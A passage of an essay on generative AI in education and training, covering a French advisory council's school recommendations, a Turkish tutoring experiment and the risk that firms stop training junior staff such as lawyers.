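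France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, offers schools more definite guidance than de Rosnay did. Its *Sortir de la clandestinité* ("coming out of hiding") recommends a national teacher-training programme and lessons about AI from primary school. The council also wants changes to teaching and assessment, attention to the cognitive risks of generative AI, and a conference to agree on age limits. It favours "Socratic" applications that guide the pupil, which resemble the tutoring version in the Turkish experiment. The experiment suggests that these are safer than an ordinary chatbot, but does not yet give schools reason to expect better exam results. Changing assessment may matter as much, because a teacher who marks only homework sees the equivalent of the experiment's practice scores and may miss a loss in learning.

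The same problem continues after school. A junior lawyer learns to recognise a weak contract partly by drafting weak ones and having a senior colleague correct them. If the firm has an AI write the first drafts instead, it saves her salary now but may have no one able to check them in ten years. Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to its competitors and hire their experienced staff later. Better schools would not remove that incentive, so putting education first would also mean finding someone to pay for beginners to learn at work.
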